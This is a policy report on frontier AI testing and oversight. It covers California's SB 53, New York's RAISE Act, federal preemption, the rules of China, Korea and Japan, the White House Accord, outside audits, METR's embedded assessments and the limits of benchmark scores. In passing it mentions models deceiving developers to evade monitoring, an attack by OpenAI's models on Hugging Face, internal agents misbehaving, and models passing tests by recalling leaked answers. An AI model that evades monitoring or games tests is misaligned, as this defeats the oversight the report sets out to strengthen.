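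The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The wording on cyber-attacks covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own, but apparently not one that helps a criminal gang plan and direct the same attack.

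A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them
- applies safeguards based on the results
- reviews those results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards

When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. This requirement can cover a model that staff use for months before customers can, but the public has no right to read the summary.

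SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a company's promise to test becomes a legal duty. The law doesn't specify any tests itself, so the duty depends on what the company promised. A company that promised an uplift study with 200 participants before every major release would break the law if it skipped one, while a company that promised "appropriate evaluations" could ask its model a hundred multiple-choice questions and reasonably argue that it had complied.

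A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule would make changes like Anthropic's rewording of its research threshold public, but it wouldn't prevent them.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, doesn't report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company €15 million. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers.

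Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exemption is sensible, because otherwise every good red team would generate many incident reports, but it means that the state may not learn of the earliest evidence of a problem.

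### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. The amendments removed the ban, which had directly tied a finding of danger to a decision about release. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her first signature to 19 December 2025 and the amended version to 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

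The amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's definitions of covered models, large developers and catastrophic risk, but is stricter in several ways. Developers must describe their testing policies "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A repeat violation can cost $3 million. The state must also approve any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use.

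Large developers must file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that identifies their owners and contacts, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without having filed it. Their fees pay for the office. The office can also write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. It could probably require developers to disclose how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, but probably not to run a particular test.

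### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI began before either law existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. The same article reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

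In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so they don't by themselves repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

A federal statute could override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The draft's main sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency,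 outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law on audits as examples of the laws the bill is aimed at.

In exchange, the July bill offered more than either state law. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Renewing the suspension would require a fresh finding. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also included help with cyber weapons, which would close the gap in California's definition.

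On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the bill, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

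Industry's main argument for a single national law is that companies can't follow fifty different ones. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. Conflicting requirements are a real problem, but a much smaller one for frontier testing, because New York copied most of the text of California's law and one framework could presumably satisfy both.

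Some defenders of state AI laws may be willing to leave national-scale risks to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a broad federal override of state laws but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, with the federal government overseeing national and international risks and states governing how people use AI in areas they already regulate.

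### China's tests with pass marks

China specifies what companies must test and what score they need. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment from providers of public-facing services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include the main chatbots. The provider tests the service itself or hires someone else to do it, and submits the results when it registers with the internet regulator.

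A technical document from February 2024, which China turned into a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy, violations of privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permissible ones, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

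These are safeguard tests in the report's terms, and they mainly cover censorship and consumer protection. The 2024 document directed providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no test for them. The pass mark would also be far too low for such dangers. If a model wrongly answers 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 versions of a request has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^50).

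The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company that builds a model for its own researchers, or only for customers abroad, doesn't need the assessment. Chinese developers may well test for frontier risks, but these rules don't require them to.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that these duties apply only to models that meet three conditions: training compute of at least 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology, and a sufficiently severe potential impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore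 fall outside the Korean category, but in Europe it would count as a systemic risk unless its developer persuaded the Commission otherwise.

The Act requires an assessment but does not name any catastrophic danger, such as weapons or loss of control, that the assessment should cover. It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although in the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on further rules for the largest models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

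Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no duty to test and no penalties. Companies that use AI must cooperate with national and local government measures, and the government can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI is stricter, but it applies only to companies that sell to the government. It requires testing through check sheets, verification before release, and another check after a major update.

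A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". That may well be true of firms that deal with the ministry every year, but it is less clear that a developer in San Francisco would feel the same pressure.

| | What it covers | Must the developer test? | What it must publish or report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties for revenue above $500 million | Only as its own framework provides | Framework, assessment summaries, incidents | $1 million per violation |
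| New York, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The same, plus ownership | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Public services that can influence opinion | Yes, mainly on content, with pass marks | Results to the regulator | Suspension of the service |
| South Korea | Models above 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions | It must assess risks; no test specified | Results to the ministry | 30 million won |
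| Japan | AI in general | No | Nothing specific | None |

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have no domestic company like OpenAI or DeepSeek to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions in this position, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU itself. They counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the twenty include France, where Mistral is based, and Canada, where Cohere is based.

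The researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each relevant provision from its original text, and recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing. Language models helped extract most of the records, a researcher checked each one against the source, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

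The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Of the 136 provisions governments have written about evaluation, only six, or 4%, are binding, and two of those cover only what public bodies do.

The researchers are inconsistent about how many of the six apply to model developers. Their summary says that only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate models, but their detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's Act. The summary seems more accurate, because Article 30 mainly supports voluntary certification and asks companies offering AI for high-impact uses to try to obtain it. Korea's duty to assess risk is binding, but a developer could arguably meet it without running the kind of test that the EU requires.

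Ninety of the 136 provisions involve self-assessment, while 30 allow or require an independent tester. Many provisions specify a type of test but no benchmark or definition of failure. Uplift studies appear only twice, in the EU's code and in a British description of AISI's methods.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain, Canada, Japan and the others built institutes that can measure a danger but depend on the developer or another part of government to address it. Schwab and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the institutes' mandates, since the technical capacity already exists. Giving the institutes powers would be quicker than building new bodies, but they could lose some of the cooperation that AISI relies on.

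The 22% figure isn't a worldwide estimate, because the researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately. It also excludes defence and national security. The researchers generally made one record per section of a document, so a long guidance paper can count for more than a short, strict law. Their categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, as they acknowledge, so the EU was bound to do well. The shortage of binding duties on developers is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the documents.

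Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require developers to evaluate their models, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

### Who should choose the tests?

The case for California's approach is that it requires little extra work from developers that already publish a framework and system cards, and that it doesn't go out of date quickly. When models start to get full marks on a hacking test, the developer can replace the test the same week, while a legislature might need a year to amend a statute. SB 53 also gives some legal force to the voluntary and previously unenforceable promises that companies had made since Seoul.

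China's rules show the danger of letting the state choose what models are tested for. The rules are precise and easy to check, and they cover what worried the government that wrote them. An American or European legislature would choose different tests, but it could also choose the wrong ones, or good ones that models soon learn to pass.

Leaving the choice to developers exposes a careful company to more legal risk than a careless one. The attorney general can enforce every specific promise in a framework, so the company's lawyers have good reason to replace "we will run an uplift study" with "we may consider further testing". Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. Public embarrassment might restrain a well-known company, but it has less effect on a developer that few people have heard of. Readers also can't easily compare results when each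 company designs its own tests.

A law could avoid much of this by setting minimum requirements for testing and letting developers choose their methods. It might list the dangers that every developer must test for, require a serious attempt to draw out the model's full ability, and make the developer explain its choice of tests. The EU's code works roughly like this for the companies that sign it, and the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could do the same. This would cost more than requiring publication alone, but most of the extra cost would fall on companies that currently do too little.

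California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. From that date, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of incidents, but neither agency has to examine the quality of the developers' tests.

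## Outside auditors and assessors

California's agencies don't have to check whether a developer's tests were any good. An assessor independent of the developer could do that. A few such assessors already work with leading AI companies, and six companies have promised to hire one by the end of 2026.

### Testing a model and auditing its developer

A tester might check whether a model can plan a cyber-attack, while an auditor checks whether the developer had good grounds for announcing that it can't, really ran the tests it describes, and has safeguards that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, defines auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to non-public information to do this.

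An auditor may be able to assess a developer's claims without testing the model. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it examined the company's reasoning, which relied partly on a survey of staff about using its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence for reasons that more tests of the model wouldn't have exposed: its sample size, the framing and detail of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

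A good audit result doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a company can fully comply with a testing policy that omits an important danger. The European code of practice mainly calls for outside testers, while the newest American commitment is mainly about auditors.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

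- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

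The internal team would be new for some developers, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received no points for internal audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers had studied internal audit much less than outside evaluation.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though the signatories accept that turning it into law may make sense later.

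The companies agreed on dates only on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

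An auditor hired on the last permitted day could spend its first month without any standards to audit against, and the standards it later receives will be the company's own.

Checking that controls are "operating as intended" is also a weak test. If a company intends to review one in a thousand of its AI agents' actions and does so, its controls are operating as intended. An auditor could confirm this without asking whether one in a thousand is enough.

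Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business, but she is right about these omissions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to work on standards.

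The accord also doesn't specify what access an auditor gets, and Stan notes that it sets no date for finishing an audit. The board committee sees the report, but the company hasn't promised to show it to the government or the public. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the committee should ensure that the company fixes it, but the company has no deadline and doesn't have to stop using the model in the meantime. One signatory could host a team of specialists for six months while another paid a consultancy for a week, and both would have complied with the accord.

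### Laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these bills.

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an audit. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's main section, which covers publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how they use third parties. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance, so a vague framework would again be easy to satisfy.

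California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 provides for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Buyers can use the register to see who offers audits, but the working groups still have to decide what makes an auditor good.

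Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. Legislators could consider a licensing bill early in 2027.

Illinois requires audits before California has written standards for them or Virginia has decided whether to license anyone. The FRONTIER Act was designed to override Illinois's requirement, among other laws.

### What an assessor can check at each level of access

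The value of an audit depends heavily on what the assessor can see.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer can get from the model | Abilities behind the refusals; anything that happens before release |
| An unreleased version, perhaps without safeguards | The model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards | How the developer uses the model itself |
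| The model's internals, including its weights | What further training brings out, and some of what happens inside the model as it answers | How staff supervise the model |
| Private documents and data | Whether public claims match the company's own evidence | Whether the documents are complete and match daily practice |
| Staff, documents and live systems | Whether controls work on the systems the company really uses | Whatever the company keeps out of scope |

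*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors have tested a version of the model over an internet connection. This can work well for measuring hacking skills, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a developer would notice one of its own agents misbehaving, which depends on the permissions, logs and people around the agent.

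*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to show such differences with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit that The Decoder describes as roughly current practice, with limited testing and restricted access. AAL-4 involves continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. According to The Decoder, the designers of the levels call AAL-4 "treaty-grade", presumably because countries that distrust each other would need that much certainty.

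The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can currently mean anything from a few days of testing a chatbot to months of work inside a company. If the accord had named a level, it would have been much harder for its signatories to choose an easy audit.

### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

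METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. They could ask staff how the data had been put together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

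Charnock and colleagues want developers to move from these short pilots to continuous assessments of three things: how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Under their proposal:

- Assessors see what the company's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers see, and the company gives a reason whenever it refuses a request.
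- Assessors publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- The company may redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor discloses whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.
- A named senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems go to the board.
- The company publishes which recommendations it will adopt and how.

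Charnock and colleagues argue that deep access is often safer on site than remotely, which could matter to companies worried that more access means more leaks. A remote assessor needs login details that work over the internet, and criminals could steal them. An assessor in a locked room with a company laptop is easier to supervise. European Central Bank inspectors already work roughly like this inside banks.

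Legal exposure is a harder problem. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI assessor's notes could become evidence in the same way. While assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but if companies withdrew whenever the findings were bad, only reassuring reports would be published.

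In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could leave without anyone announcing it. Unlike under some earlier agreements, they had no right to approve the report, but METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to host embedded assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later made a similar promise. By mid-October a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had arguably met the accord's requirement for an outside assessor before there was a deadline.

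Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks Amodei has an "extremely naive" idea of what the job requires. He told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also fears that auditors who work in a company's offices and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, a law professor and consultancy director, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

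That danger is real, and rotating the assessors or having a second team review their work might reduce it. Keeping assessors off-site would eliminate it, but then nobody independent could inspect the systems where the recent incidents began.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best public example of what an assessor can learn from private data and how little of it may reach readers. The work was separate from the embedded team's and began earlier. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress.

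METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, efficiency gains, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

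METR measured the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Twelve months of work had therefore produced as much progress as about 23 months would have before (range 18 to 34).

Scores for unreleased models strengthened the evidence for this result. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models' scores make that reading hard to sustain. An assessor with only a customer's access would have had to rely on the weaker evidence from public models.

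The cause was harder to find. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, which ruled out one explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found such self-reports hard to interpret.

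A twelvefold gain for individuals could fit with a doubling for the company. If 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the other 45% did not speed up, the whole job would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.5). The slow 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish. But the staff may also have overestimated their gains, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

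METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which are easier to score than open-ended work. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. It saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. Its staff disagreed about some of this, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

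METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The company could redact any non-public information, so most of the key evidence is missing from METR's public version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help readers see that the conclusion rests largely on hidden evidence, but readers still can't check the conclusion.

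Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public risk report of August had put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but the private version gave that estimate with less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Testing the model would not have revealed this difference. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.

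Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That seems a sensible compromise between publishing everything and hiding most of it. The worry that rivals would copy the details is a weak reason to withhold the details from a few cleared officials.

### How far the comparison with accountants goes

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition notes that investors trust large companies' accounts because accounting firms stake their reputations on the accuracy of those accounts. The comparison is useful, but it does not hold in several respects.

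AI developers that pay their assessors are following the same practice as listed companies, which pay their own auditors. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this support, and METR couldn't get the same data elsewhere. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Full operational independence is hard for any group that studies frontier models to achieve.

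In the United States, a committee of independent directors appoints a listed company's auditor, so that the finance department can't pick a lenient one. Under the accord, a similar committee receives the auditor's reports but doesn't choose the auditor. Letting the committee choose, and requiring the company to explain any change of assessor, would add very little burden.

There should also be limits on where assessors work next. In the United States, senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join one of the developer's competitors, which would protect trade secrets. A waiting period before joining the developer itself matters more for independence, because assessors may go easy on a company they hope will hire them.

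Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. The coalition cites this as proof that auditors have a lot to lose, but it also shows that a large, experienced auditor can approve false accounts. Investors who relied on a bad audit can often sue the auditor. It is much less clear who could sue an AI assessor, since the victims of a cyber-attack probably never read the assessor's report. Heavy liability might not help, because a small non-profit could not pay the damages and might stop doing assessments.

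Accountants compare a company's books with detailed rules that investors also know. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, and NIST's 2023 risk management framework is voluntary. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and without a standard there is little basis for disputing a redaction. Financial accounts also cover a completed year, whereas a developer may change its models and monitoring every week, so an annual audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date before it is published.

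Desai praises a joint product already on sale from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines an established security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could help a company choose an AI supplier, but it doesn't settle how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and no accounting firm has special expertise in that question.

AIUC also helps fund AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage founded to promote independent audits. Employees of leading AI companies have given money too, according to The Decoder. Insurers, certifiers and audit firms all gain if governments make audits compulsory, and they are among those most likely to be consulted on the rules. None of this discredits the case for audits.

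Finding qualified auditors may be the most immediate difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported a shortage in January, well before the accord. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and AI companies hire the same experts. AVERI was aiming to raise $13 million for a staff of 14. Six companies are due to have an auditor by 31 December, so general audit firms will probably check much of the procedures and paperwork, and the few specialist groups will have to choose which developers' models and live systems to examine.

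## What a test result can and cannot show

An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test and reported the score honestly. It is harder to tell whether the score supports the company's conclusion.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and wants a regulator to accept that the model would be little help to someone attacking a hospital's network. The regulator can rely on that conclusion only if:

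- the model did about as well on the tasks as it is able to
- it solved them itself, without having seen or stolen the answers
- the tasks measure the skills that such an attack requires
- the model behaves in real use roughly as it did in the test
- failures that testers saw rarely or never are also rare enough across millions of uses

Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the score.

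### Why a capability score is a lower bound

If a model completes a task by itself, it can do the task. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A capability test therefore establishes only the least a model can do.

The British institute AISI recently measured the effect of one of these choices, the token budget that testers usually set to limit how much text an agent can process. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can finish 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this estimate for the best models from about two hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator who saw only the low-budget figures would underestimate both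 what the models can do and how fast they are improving.

AISI chose a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable over time, and acknowledged that the results therefore understate what models can do. The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but the results are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks are long tasks. No model finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens. In an earlier study, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%. The person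 running the model could get this improvement without special skill by paying for more tokens.

Extra tokens help much less in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
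|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold, so more tokens probably don't improve them much. The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

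These scores could also be too high for some purposes. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted the best one. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. This setup is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked. It is less realistic for a beginner following a chemistry protocol, who may not know which of five answers is correct.

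Sometimes a model fails a test before it reaches the part that measures the ability in question. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial equipment, but the model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation and did not finish. The result is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Testers can reduce the problem by running a model at several budgets and publishing all the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers know that it understates the model's ability. If it has stayed flat over a wide range of budgets, the testers have better grounds for calling it a limit, although different software around the model might still raise it. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. Testing at large budgets is expensive, since 50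 million tokens cost 20 times as much as 2.5 million. Regulators could improve reporting more cheaply by requiring the budget, tools and number of attempts next to every score.

### Leaked questions and held-out tests

A high score proves ability only if the model worked out the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers, so a model may pass by recalling the answers. Developers can also tune their models to a well-known test without training on its answers.

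The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions stay secret. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published results from one called DualChem, which it developed with input from CAISSI, the American government's testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so it was essential to use questions they had never seen.

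DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. Models often identified questions as potentially dangerous but still answered most of them.

This doesn't necessarily mean that their safeguards failed. Every question has an innocent reading, and a model that refused them all would be useless to a chemistry student. It is more worrying that the models' ratings of how dangerous each question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings, because a model that judges danger poorly can't choose well between answering and refusing.

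NIST, CAISI's parent agency, launched a broader platform for held-out tests in July 2026. Developers can volunteer models for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), and outside groups can supply private data and a task. NIST (2026) plans to expand the platform in four phases to hundreds of tests and publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

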